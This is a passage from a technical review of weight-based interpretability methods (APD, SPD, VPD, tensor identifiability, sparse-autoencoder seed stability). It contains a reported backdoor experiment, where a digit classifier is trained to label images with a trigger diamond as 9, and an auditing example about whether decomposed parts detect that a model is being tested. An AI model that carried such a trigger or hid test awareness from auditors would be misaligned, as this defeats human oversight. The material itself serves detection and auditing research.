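Part of this tensor has no effect, however. The layer applies both input indices to the same vector x, so only the average of B_kij and B_kji matters. In the averaged tensor, neuron h contributes the matrix

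Q_h = ½(l_h r_hᵀ + r_h l_hᵀ)

for its input side, multiplied by d_h for its output side. If the two read vectors are not proportional, Q_h has rank two. Written as a CP decomposition, each neuron then needs two terms with the same write vector, and two terms with proportional vectors for one index are exactly what makes a CP decomposition non-unique. The result we need is the one for block terms, which fixes each matrix Q_h as a whole.

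A simple version follows from Jennrich's method. Suppose that the 2R read vectors are linearly independent and no two write vectors are proportional. Take two different weighted sums of the output slices, X₁ and X₂. Each neuron contributes an eigenvalue to X₂X₁⁻¹ that appears twice, and the corresponding eigenvectors span the same plane as the neuron's two read vectors. With suitable weights, different neurons have different eigenvalues, so the eigenvectors determine each neuron's plane, and with it Q_h and d_h, up to scale.

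The proof needs at least twice as many input dimensions as neurons. This version doesn't cover the MLP layers of language models, which usually have several times as many neurons as input dimensions. Comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns doesn't rule out uniqueness for these layers, but it can't prove it either. With 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the averaged tensor has about 227 million distinct entries, each giving one equation, while 3,072 neurons with 2,302 free numbers each have only about 7 million unknowns.

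If two neurons share a write vector, their split is not unique. For any number t,

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = x₁(x₂ + tx₃) + x₃(x₄ − tx₁),

so two neurons can divide the same computation in infinitely many ways.

### Eigenvectors for a chosen output

Pearce and colleagues do not decompose the whole tensor at once. They choose an output direction u and add up the output slices with the entries of u as weights. This gives one symmetric matrix Q, from which they compute the eigenvectors v_i and eigenvalues λ_i. The output along u is then

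λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + … .

The formula is exact, and no term involves two different eigenvectors. As with the SVD, the eigenvectors are unique only because they must be perpendicular. They therefore match the layer's read vectors only if the read vectors are perpendicular too.

The eigenvectors also depend on u. For example, in a layer with two neurons whose outputs are x₁² and (x₁ + x₂)², the read directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1).

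| Output direction u | Matrix Q | Eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (1, 1) | rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) | (0.85, 0.53) and (−0.53, 0.85) |

The eigendecomposition of a slice uses only that slice. For the sum of the two outputs, neither eigenvector of the slice is a read direction. Jennrich's method uses two slices and finds both read directions. If X₁ is the slice for u = (1, 1) and X₂ is the slice for u = (1, 2), then X₂X₁⁻¹ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), and its eigenvectors are the read directions, (1, 0) and (1, 1).

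In an image classifier, the natural output directions are the classes. In a model of handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues found that only a few eigenvalues per digit were large and that the leading eigenvectors looked like strokes of the digit. The leading eigenvectors of separately trained models had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Computing the eigenvectors for a given network and output direction involves no randomness, so this agreement is evidence that training finds similar functions. It is not evidence that the eigenvectors, which are perpendicular, are the right parts.

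The method works well when the computation is a square. In one test, the label depended on whether an image resembled either a target image or its negative. The network had one large positive eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector alone was enough for the task. But an eigenvector can also combine different patterns, because (v·x)² is large whether v·x is strongly positive or strongly negative. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, found eigenvectors for the digit 1 whose positive and negative parts match 1s with different slants.

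The method can also be extended to several layers by using each eigenvector of one layer as an output direction for the layer below. The number of eigenvectors then grows exponentially with depth. With 300 dimensions per layer, two layers give up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit, all of which depend on the output direction chosen for the top layer.

The middle layers of a language model have no classes to supply output directions. Pearce and colleagues take these directions from sparse autoencoders, so anything arbitrary in the autoencoder's features carries over to the result. Their alternative is an SVD of the flattened tensor, which doesn't require choosing directions in advance but again forces the directions it finds to be perpendicular. They expect this constraint to limit interpretability when many eigenvalues are large, and suggest relaxing it with sparse dictionary learning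 on the tensor.

### When the two read vectors can be recovered

A neuron's matrix Q_h determines its two read vectors, because the polynomial (l·x)(r·x) factors into linear terms in only one way, apart from order and scale. This removes the rotation ambiguity that a rank-two matrix usually has.

The eigenvalues show when such a factorization exists. Those of Q_h are

½(l·r + |l||r|) and ½(l·r − |l||r|),

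so if the read vectors are not proportional, one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative. In that case the read vectors are, up to scale,

√λ₊ v₊ + √|λ₋| v₋ and √λ₊ v₊ − √|λ₋| v₋.

For example, a neuron with read vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) computes x₁² + x₁x₂. The symmetric matrix of this quadratic form has eigenvalues 1.21 and −0.21, with eigenvectors (0.92, 0.38) and (−0.38, 0.92). Neither eigenvector is a read vector, but the formula returns multiples of (1, 1) and (1, 0).

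| Nonzero eigenvalues of Q | As one product | As a sum or difference of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Two, with opposite signs | One way | Infinitely many, unless the directions must be perpendicular |
| Two, with the same sign | Impossible | Infinitely many, unless the directions must be perpendicular |
| One | One way, with proportional read vectors | One way, with a single square |

The same factoring can apply to a matrix Q that combines many neurons, if two eigenvalues dominate it. Pearce and colleagues describe such a case in a small language model trained on stories. One output feature is active on words like "not" and raises the probability of words with the opposite sentiment. Its Q has two dominant eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Factoring the two corresponding terms gives read directions about 92 degrees apart, each roughly halfway between the eigenvectors.

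These directions fit what Pearce and colleagues observed. The input features that drive the output fall into two groups, negation and sentiment. A feature from either group has almost no effect alone, but one from each group together have a strong effect. A product does this if one read vector responds to negation and the other to sentiment. The two eigenvectors are then roughly the sum and the difference of those directions, which makes them harder to name. The match is approximate, because the two-eigenvector formula correlated at only 0.76 with the feature's activation on inputs where it was active.

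Here the unique mechanism is one product that many neurons compute together, rather than a single neuron. This result still depends on the choice of output direction and on ignoring the smaller eigenvalues.

### Deep polynomial networks

The results so far in this section concern one layer, or the derivatives of a shallow network. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, prove a result for any number of layers. In their networks, each hidden neuron raises one dot product to a fixed power, such as 2. They ask whether the function the whole network computes determines its weights, up to reordering and rescaling the neurons. As with ReLU networks, this is a different question from how to split known weights.

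For two weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and power r, the function corresponds to a tensor with r + 1 indices. Its CP decomposition has one term per hidden neuron, with the outgoing weights as the vector for one index and the incoming weights as the vector for each of the others. If k₁ is the Kruskal rank of W₁ᵀ and k₂ that of W₂, the version of Kruskal's theorem for more than three indices requires

k₂ + rk₁ ≥ 2d₁ + r,

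where d₁ is the number of hidden neurons. For almost all weights, each Kruskal rank is as large as the size of its matrix allows. With d₀ inputs and d₂ outputs the condition becomes

r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₁, d₂)) / (min(d₀, d₁) − 1).

The theorem for deep networks builds on this case. A network is finitely identifiable if, for almost all weights, only finitely many settings give the same function, apart from reordering and rescaling. Let the layer widths be d₀, d₁, …, d_L, and let m_ℓ be the smallest width from the input up to layer ℓ. For every hidden layer ℓ, take the one-hidden-layer network with m_(ℓ−1) inputs, d_ℓ hidden neurons, d_(ℓ+1) outputs and the same power as layer ℓ. If each of these networks is finitely identifiable, so is the deep one.

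If any pair of successive layers fails, the deep network fails. The theorem's guarantee in the other direction uses the smallest width so far instead of the actual width of the preceding layer, so a narrow early layer makes the condition harder to meet in all later layers. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* therefore slightly overstates this result by summarizing it as an equivalence between the deep network and its pairs of successive layers.

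Usevich and colleagues derive several width conditions for networks without biases.

- If no layer is wider than the one before it, and every layer except possibly the output has at least two neurons, squares are enough. With a single output, the last hidden layer needs a power of at least 3.
- If the widths shrink to a bottleneck of width d_b and then grow again, squares are enough up to the bottleneck. Each later hidden layer must satisfy d_ℓ ≤ r_ℓ(d_b − 1). After a bottleneck of 10, squares allow up to 18 neurons per layer by this rule, and a stronger tensor theorem raises the limit to 45.
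- For any widths of at least two before the output, a power of at least 2d_ℓ − 1 in every hidden layer is enough. The previous bound grew with the square of the width.

The simple formula is harder to satisfy when the hidden layer is wide. For 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 outputs, it requires a power of at least 8. With a power of 2, identifiability is impossible above 295,296 hidden neurons, but the formula leaves a wide range of smaller widths undecided.

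Usevich and colleagues include biases by treating them as weights on an extra input that always equals 1. With biases included, networks whose layers never widen are still finitely identifiable when the activation function squares its input.

They conjecture that for almost all weights there is only one setting rather than finitely many. Particular networks can still have more than one, as in their example with the outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². A network can compute x₁² and x₂² in its first hidden layer, take their sum and difference, and square both. Another network of the same size first computes (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)² and combines them into x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂. It then squares these two quantities. The first square is one output, and the first square minus the second is the other. Every pair of successive layers in both networks has a unique representation, but the two networks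 use different intermediate quantities to compute the same function.

Bilinear layers fall outside the theorem. A product is a difference of squares,

(l·x)(r·x) = ¼((l + r)·x)² − ¼((l − r)·x)²,

so a bilinear neuron corresponds to two squaring neurons with proportional write vectors. These are among the exceptions that "almost all weights" leaves out, and, as the table of eigenvalues shows, the squares are indeed not unique.

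### Comparing networks without decomposing them

Comparing networks in a way that doesn't depend on how their weights are written also avoids the problem. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks built from bilinear layers and a similar form of attention. The output of such a network is a polynomial in its input, so a single large tensor A describes it. Averaging A over all orders of its input indices removes the parts that don't affect the output, and the averaged tensor corresponds one-to-one to the function the network computes.

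Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine of the angle between two such tensors:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖).

The similarity equals 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. A layer that computes x₁x₂ with one neuron and a layer that computes it as a difference of two squares therefore have similarity 1, even though their weight matrices have different shapes. An algorithm computes the inner products layer by layer, without building the full tensors.

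Similarity scores below 1 depend on the choice of inner product. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the average product of the two outputs over inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, which they can compute from the weights alone. This gives x₁² and x₂² a similarity of 1/3, while the plain sum of products of the entries gives 0. The same pairs of networks have a similarity of 1 under both inner products.

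The test of the measure used a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers, then given a backdoor meant to make it classify any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The attack succeeded 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean test images was 81%. The test compared checkpoints from before and after the attack. The table shows the average similarity within each period minus the average similarity between periods, so a higher number means a clearer change.

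| Measure | Change detected |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs worked best, but only with images that contained the trigger. In a test on modular addition, tensor similarity showed the network reorganizing long after its validation accuracy had jumped to 100%. It also revealed distinct phases in the training of a two-layer attention model on text, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

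For parameter decomposition, the measure could show whether blocks from two runs compute the same function even if the runs divide them differently. It can't distinguish between the divisions, because every way of splitting a block has the same sum and therefore the same tensor. It also weights Gaussian inputs equally in all directions, so two networks that behave alike on real text can still have a low similarity. The whole network must also be polynomial, which excludes models with softmax attention or GELU neurons, such as the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD.

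## What the methods recover in toy models and across random seeds

No theorem guarantees that APD, SPD or VPD returns the same parts every time, so the evidence must come from experiments. In toy models, researchers can check whether a method finds mechanisms they already know. Nobody knows the mechanisms in a language model, so the best available check is to run the method from two random seeds and compare the results.

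### The toy model of superposition

In the toy model of superposition, the expected decomposition has one part for each column of W, the matrix that maps the inputs to the narrow layer. Braun and colleagues tested APD on two versions of this model, one with five inputs in two dimensions and one with 40 inputs in ten. Bushnaq and colleagues later tested SPD on the same two versions.

Both groups scored the results by mean max cosine similarity. For each column of W, they found the part whose matching column points in the most similar direction, then averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs. A score of 1 means every column has a counterpart pointing in exactly the same direction. The length ratio compares the lengths of the matched columns.

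| Model | Method | Mean max cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 inputs, with identity matrix | SPD | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 inputs, with identity matrix | SPD | 1.000 | 1.031 |

In the smaller model, SPD had 20 subcomponents, and 15 of them shrank to almost nothing. APD's components point in the right directions but are 7 to 11% too short. APD worked on the five-input model only after Braun and colleagues changed how it computed attributions.

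This is an easy case for uniqueness because the split into columns is essentially the only best decomposition. The scores show that gradient descent can find it, but they are not evidence about networks where several decompositions are equally good.

The known mechanisms also line up with neurons, since each depends on a single entry of the input. SPD trains with Adam, which scales the step for each parameter separately and so doesn't treat all directions alike. A method with a slight preference for coordinate axes could do well here merely because the mechanisms lie along those axes.

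### The added identity matrix

The last two rows of the table come from models with an identity matrix between the two halves. APD failed on these models. SPD found two sizeable subcomponents in the 2×2 identity matrix and ten in the 10×10 one, and in both cases they added up to the identity.

Given the ranks of the two matrices, SPD could not have used fewer than two and ten components. It could have used more by splitting the matrix further, so the fact that it didn't is informative. The cosine scores cover only W, so they don't show whether the directions inside the identity matrix are arbitrary. Comparing spans wouldn't show this either, because any two independent vectors in a plane span the whole plane. Testing it would require comparing the directions themselves over many seeds.

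In theory, the directions are partly constrained. When one feature is active at a time, ten splits tie for the lowest average number of subcomponents, 1.6 instead of 2.

But the training loss is only slightly lower for the ten good splits than for an arbitrary one. Each input is nonzero 5% of the time, so exactly one is nonzero on 20.4% of samples and two or more on 2.3%. Averaged over all samples, a good split needs 0.37 subcomponents and an arbitrary split needs 0.45. At SPD's importance weight of 0.003, this difference lowers the loss by 0.00024. In practice, the identity matrix therefore probably behaves like a block whose directions can rotate, even though the exact requirement allows only ten choices.

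### Compressed computation

In the next toy model, a network with 50 ReLU neurons must compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. Each input x is nonzero 1% of the time. A fixed random embedding maps the inputs into a 1,000-dimensional space before they reach the neurons, so the mechanisms' input directions aren't aligned with the coordinate axes. This makes the test fairer than the previous one, although each mechanism still corresponds to a single input.

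Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components because some stop being used during training. APD found one component for each of the 100 inputs. Braun and colleagues then ablated half the components at random. The output error rose only a little when they spared the components for the active inputs, and rose a lot when they didn't. Some components also carried part of a second input's function, so ablating them damaged the output when that second input was active.

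SPD divided the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per input, and each used nearly the same neurons as the original network. The count of 100 is weak evidence by itself, because this run had exactly 100 subcomponents available. The deeper models described below had 400 or 500 available per matrix, and SPD still used about one per input.

For the matrix leading out of the neurons, SPD's block of 50 subcomponents is the size one would expect, unlike APD's split into about 100 parts. SPD's directions are harder to justify. An inactive ReLU neuron outputs zero, so a subcomponent that reads only that neuron is unnecessary whenever the neuron is inactive. A subcomponent that reads a mixture of neurons is needed whenever any of them is active. Inputs are positive and negative equally often, so, ignoring biases, each neuron is inactive on half of the samples with one nonzero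 input. Splitting the matrix by neuron would then require 25 subcomponents on such a sample instead of 50.

So by the exact requirement, the neuron split is better and the 50 subcomponents aren't a true block. Dropping 25 subcomponents again lowers the loss very little, by 0.00025 at an importance weight of 0.00001. SPD's noisy directions may reflect only where training stopped.

### Mechanisms spread over several layers

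Braun and colleagues also divided the 50 neurons between two successive layers, so that the network computed each function partly in one layer and partly in the other. APD, now with 200 components, again found components for single inputs, and these spanned both layers, but more components handled two inputs. With three layers, APD became too sensitive to its settings.

SPD worked on both the two-layer and three-layer models. In the two-layer model, it found 100 subcomponents in each matrix leading into neurons, and the 50 in the output matrices acted together across the layers. It found the same pattern in the three-layer model, which had 102 inputs and 51 neurons.

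These results depended on the random seed, which Bushnaq and colleagues tentatively attribute to unlucky initial values. In the two-layer model, the subcomponents also gave neurons slightly too much influence, for reasons the researchers could not identify. So two runs can differ because one of them trained badly, even when the right answer is known.

### Splitting under high sparsity pressure

Bushnaq and colleagues varied the importance weight in the one-layer model and recorded which subcomponents SPD marked as important when a single input was set to 0.75. When the weight was too low, several subcomponents in the first matrix responded to the same input. When it was too high, SPD split the output matrix into roughly one subcomponent per input instead of 50 subcomponents. Many of these also had small importances on other inputs, the main importances fell far below 1, and the reconstruction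 error was high.

The extra splitting of the output matrix, into 100 parts instead of 50, largely disappeared once Bushnaq and colleagues stopped SPD from using negative masks, which had made training unstable. The splitting therefore probably doesn't show that the matrix has both a 50-part description and a rougher 100-part one that trades accuracy for sparsity.

The 100-part decomposition was therefore mostly a product of the implementation. It would probably have appeared with every new seed, so rerunning the method would not have revealed its origin.

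### Small transformers

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* applied SPD to a transformer with two attention layers of one head each. A special token appears twice in the input, the second time at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed its first appearance. The model needs the first layer to add information about the previous token at each position, and the second layer to use that information to find the token that followed the special one.

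SPD needed a single subcomponent in each of five of the six query, key and value matrices. In the second layer's value matrix it needed 11, with about five active at a time, presumably because this matrix has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The active subcomponents reproduced the model's answers almost perfectly, but not its attention in the first layer, where the KL divergence between the original and reconstructed attention patterns was 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second. Most of the first layer's attention has no influence on the answer, so a loss computed on the answer does not determine that part of the attention.

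Christensen and Riggs also decomposed GPT-2-small on two sentences, one linking Kobe Bryant to basketball and one linking Tiger Woods to golf. SPD marked 96 subcomponents as active. Suppressing the subcomponents in the first MLP that responded to an athlete's name made the correct sport much less likely and hardly affected the other sentence. This is good evidence that those directions matter to the two facts, but not that they are the only such directions, since two sentences leave most of each read vector unconstrained.

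### How well VPD reproduces a language model

The largest test so far is VPD's decomposition of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on a broad collection of English text and code. The original model's cross-entropy loss, its average error in predicting the next token, is 2.71. The sum of all subcomponents, without the remainder Δ, gives 2.72. Randomly ablating the unimportant subcomponents raises the loss to 2.84, and keeping only the important ones raises it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached a loss in that last range after 8 to 12% of its training.

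Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, which replace each MLP with a much wider layer in which few units, called latents, are active at a time. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, and in a cross-layer transcoder each latent can write to several layers. With the usual training objectives, VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the transcoders also trained on the model's final output. But when those transcoders were evaluated on different inputs from the ones they had trained on, their accuracy loss grew by a factor of 3 to 20, while VPD's barely changed.

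### The seed test

Bushnaq and colleagues then ran VPD again with another seed. Here mean max cosine similarity compares the two runs with each other, not with a known answer. For each part in one run, we find the most similar part in the other, then average the cosine similarities of these pairs.

| Objects compared | Trained | At initialization |
|---|---|---|
| VPD write vectors | 0.48 | 0.13 |
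| VPD read vectors | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD rank-one products | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD clustered components | 0.32 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on local error | 0.81 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on local error | 0.61 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on final output | 0.44 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on final output | 0.35 | – |

The figure of 0.28 makes the match look worse than it is, because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of two other cosines, one between their write vectors and one between their read vectors. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.52 gives about 0.25. Comparing the matrices does have the advantage of avoiding a sign problem. Reversing the signs of both U and V reverses both vectors but leaves the subcomponent unchanged, so a comparison of vectors can miss a perfect match unless it ignores signs.

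An average also doesn't show how the agreement is distributed across subcomponents. If every subcomponent either recurred exactly or matched no better than at initialization, a score of 0.28 would mean that 27% recurred exactly. But the score could also be 0.28 if all of them recurred roughly and none exactly. Only in the first case would we have a set of reliable parts to work with.

The scores at initialization are probably too low a baseline. The activations of a trained language model vary much more in some directions than in others, and useful read vectors have to lie in directions where the activations vary. Two unrelated read vectors will therefore be more alike after training than before. When Bushnaq and colleagues compare attention heads, they account for this by weighting random matrices according to the spread of the activations. The same kind of baseline would suit the seed test.

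The transcoder rows suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the training objective. Training on the final output instead of each layer's own output lowers the per-layer score from 0.81 to 0.44, below VPD's scores for vectors. A loss on the final output doesn't constrain activations that have no effect on later layers, which leaves more room for different solutions.

### Splitting and stronger adversaries

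A method can give consistent results across seeds without having found the network's own parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues enlarged a per-layer transcoder from about 4,000 latents to 32,000, 57% of the latents in the small one had more than one match in the large one. This is feature splitting, in which a bigger dictionary divides one general feature into several specific ones. So although these transcoders agree best across seeds, the features they find depend on how many latents the researcher provides.

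When the number of available subcomponents rose eightfold, 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents had more than one match. A match required a cosine above 0.5 between write vectors, and the average best cosine between seeds is only 0.48. Many subcomponents therefore probably had no match at all, which makes the low figure less impressive.

The number of subcomponents in use is stronger evidence. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents at all four sizes, counting those active at least once in a million tokens, while the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the transcoders' size. VPD appears to determine the number of subcomponents much better than their identity.

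It also matters whether either run meets the requirements. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the adversarial search for longer and longer on a batch of 128 texts.

| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the ablated model gives high probability to wrong tokens. Some of this damage may come from exploiting harmless interference, but Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much more robustness is possible.

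This weakens any conclusion from the seed test. Uniqueness concerns decompositions that satisfy the requirements, and these two runs satisfy them only against fairly weak adversaries. The runs could differ because there is more than one valid decomposition or because their errors differ.

### Sparse autoencoders across seeds

Researchers have studied the same problem in more detail for sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, each with about 33,000 latents, on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the vectors that detect each feature and once for the vectors that write it back. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings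 gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

By this test, the two runs shared 42% of their latents, compared with 30% for a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B. Similarities clustered into close matches and poor ones, so the average did hide a reliable subset. With nine seeds, about 35% of a run's latents still appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear meanings and accurate descriptions, so a feature can be easy to interpret and still depend on the seed.

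Longer training increased the overlap, as expected if unfinished optimization caused part of the disagreement. Larger dictionaries reduced the overlap. Autoencoders with a penalty on total activation agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of latents active.

Such results depend on the measure used. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the mean max cosine, the fraction of features whose best match exceeds 0.7, and the stricter count of shared features from Paulo and Belrose. The last two measures would show how many of VPD's components recur across seeds, which its averages do not. The paper ignores signs when it compares features.

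In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the seventh layer of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each feature reappears in another run. The average was about 0.75, but few features were near it, since many reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The unstable features were active less often and responded more to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. They also mattered less to the model's predictions, and removing them did less damage than removing a quarter as many stable features.

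The unstable features also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and they spanned nearly the same subspace from one run to another. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different seeds often produce different bases for the same region. On artificial data with known low-rank features, the autoencoders likewise recovered the right subspace but not the individual features.

This is the pattern that a block with a rotation ambiguity would produce. The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than the evidence from the artificial case. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 460 to 500 out of 768, or around 60% of the space. A random subspace of that size captures about 60% of the variance of an unrelated set of evenly spread vectors, so only overlap beyond that level supports the conclusion. A classifier that learned to recognize unstable features in one run did almost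 as well in another, which is better support because chance overlap between large subspaces would not explain it.

*PhysSAE* (2026) examines networks trained to solve differential equations from physics. Features from autoencoders trained with different seeds had an average matched cosine of about 0.35, but a measure of how localized the causal effects are stayed stable when the underlying network was retrained with different seeds. This shows that some summaries of a network can be reproducible when its individual features are not. Because the first comparison varied the autoencoder's seed and the second varied the network's, the stable measure doesn't show that the features would agree under a different comparison.

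Autoencoders can also score well without having learned much. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values do almost as well on several standard evaluations as fully trained ones. Two such runs would agree almost perfectly if they started from the same values. Paulo and Belrose found that all the autoencoders in a widely used collection for Google's Gemma 2 models started from the same seed, and they suspect that an earlier study's success in matching features between layers depended on this.

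### Telling the causes apart

We can test for rotation within a block using a single run. We take a group of subcomponents from one matrix, replace U with UM and V with VM⁻ᵀ for some rotation M, and retrain only the network that predicts importances. If the loss stays the same, the objective does not determine the original directions. If the loss rises, the original directions fit the objective better than the rotated ones, and a second run that produced different directions either found another solution or trained badly.

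Two runs can be compared by groups of parts as well as by single vectors. One way is to compare the spans of the groups' read vectors. Comparing the groups' sums is a stricter test, because two groups can read from the same subspace but transform what they read differently. Both comparisons need a baseline of random groups of the same size, because all the parts of a matrix add up to W in every run, so large groups agree by construction.

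VPD's clustered components provide a first such comparison. Their score of 0.32 is only slightly above the 0.28 for single subcomponents, which suggests that rotation inside clusters explains little of the disagreement. But because the clustering step is partly random, two runs could contain the same blocks and still group them differently.

The analysis of a single layer predicts a more specific pattern. When one part is needed on every input that needs another, the read vector of the more common part and the write vector of the rarer part can change, while the other two vectors stay fixed. To test this, one could first match parts between runs by the positions where they are important, and then compare their vectors. A good starting point is the key subcomponent in VPD's second layer that is important at 99.8% of positions. Its write vector should recur more reliably than its read vector.

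If a few separate solutions were tied, many runs would fall into a small number of clusters, with the same loss everywhere, close agreement within each cluster and poor agreement between clusters. Two seeds aren't enough to reveal these clusters, and even ten might not be if there are many ties. If poor optimization caused the disagreement, losses should differ between runs, and agreement should improve as training continues and the decompositions withstand stronger adversaries.

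High agreement between runs should also be checked, because every run may share the same bias. One can change the optimizer, the starting distribution or the number of subcomponents. One can also rotate the coordinates of the residual stream before decomposing the weights, then rotate the result back. If the neighbouring weights are rotated to match, the network still computes the same function, so a method that doesn't favour particular axes should return the same parts.

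One could test a method on a realistic network by planting a known mechanism in it. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest inserting an identity matrix into a language model and checking whether SPD recovers it as one high-rank component. Repeating this over many seeds would show whether the directions inside the component vary between seeds while its sum stays fixed.

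## Which claims about a model survive non-uniqueness

A claim about a network survives non-uniqueness if it is true under every decomposition that meets the requirements equally well. Many claims survive because they concern only what those decompositions share, such as the network's outputs or the sum of a block. A claim about one part of one decomposition is less likely to survive, because it can be false under the decomposition that a second run finds, even if neither run contains an error.

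### One block, two descriptions

Suppose a layer W = 5I receives two signals on every text, where t measures how much the text looks like a test of the model and s measures how formal it is. Both vary continuously and are almost never zero, so every text needs the whole matrix, which is therefore a block. One way to split the matrix is into a part that reads t and a part that reads s. Rotating this split by 45 degrees gives an equally good one, with parts that read t + s and t − s.

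| Claim | Parts read t and s | Parts read t + s and t − s |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the whole block erases the test signal | True | True |
| Every text needs two rank-one parts | True | True |
| Removing one part erases the test signal and spares formality | True | False |
| One part responds to the test signal alone | True | False |
| No part responds to the test signal alone | False | True |

On a text with t = 2 and s = 1, the layer outputs (10, 5). Removing the part that reads t gives (0, 5). Removing the part that reads t + s gives (2.5, −2.5), so a quarter of the test signal remains and the formality signal changes sign. Removing both parts of either split gives (0, 0).

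The last row of the table is a safety claim. An auditor who had only the 45-degree split could truthfully report that no part of it detects tests, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model can't tell when someone is testing it. It is better to ask whether any weighted sum of the parts' inner activations tracks t, because the answer is the same for every split. Rotating the read vectors within a block doesn't change their span. Here (t + s) + (t − s) = 2t, so the block carries t.

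Even that check covers only the parts that the auditor looks at. If no text in the dataset triggers a mechanism, its weights can end up in the remainder Δ. Minimality can also leave out a redundant mechanism, and parts that count as unimportant can matter jointly, as the adversarial tests of VPD showed. A single valid decomposition with a test-detecting part shows that the network can be described as having one, but to show that it has none, an auditor has to rule out such a part in every valid decomposition, using data that would trigger it.

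### Labels that are half fixed

One claim in a part's label can be reliable while another is not. In the earlier example of one part needed on all computer code and another only on Python, the Python part's write vector can be U₂ − βU₁ for any number β, where U₁ is the code part's write vector. Suppose U₁ makes semicolons more likely and U₂ makes colons more likely. The Python part then promotes colons when β = 0. With β = 1, it also suppresses semicolons. The label "needed only on Python" is correct for every β, but "suppresses semicolons" is correct only for some. Removing the Python part never changes the output on other code, but the effect on Python text depends on β.

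The automatic labels in the VPD decomposition mostly describe when a subcomponent is needed, which is the more stable half of a label. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model write each label from up to 30 text excerpts in which the subcomponent was important, and from statistics on the tokens that the decomposed model read and predicted there. Within a block, however, all the subcomponents are needed at the same positions, so only the size and sign of their activations, which change with the rotation, can distinguish their labels.

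### How many parts a behaviour uses

Even within a single decomposition, the number of subcomponents needed for a prediction can depend on how the others are ablated. Given the text "< u , v", the decomposed language model predicts a closing angle bracket. Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 subcomponents that are enough for this prediction when all the others are switched off, but the same 14 fail completely when an adversary chooses how far to ablate the others. When they used an adversary to prune subcomponents for a similar prediction, the bracket after "< u", 162 remained.

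The claim that a network closes brackets with 14 parts is incomplete unless it specifies the ablation test used. Grouping subcomponents into components adds another choice, the penalty α on each unit of rank. For exact blocks, the rank of the sum is safer to report than the number of parts because it is the same for every split.

### A prediction about an edited model

Bushnaq and colleagues also used their decomposition to edit the model by hand. Six subcomponents in one MLP matrix are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and barely active elsewhere. The researchers replaced one subcomponent's write vector with a direction that makes the token "o" more likely, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit had the intended effect and some side effects on other tokens.

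This result holds even if the decomposition isn't unique, because the edit defines a new weight matrix, and anyone can run the new model and check its predictions however they split the old matrix. But the edit's success doesn't show that the chosen subcomponent is the network's emoticon mechanism. Five other subcomponents also respond to emoticons, and a different decomposition could divide the computation among them differently.

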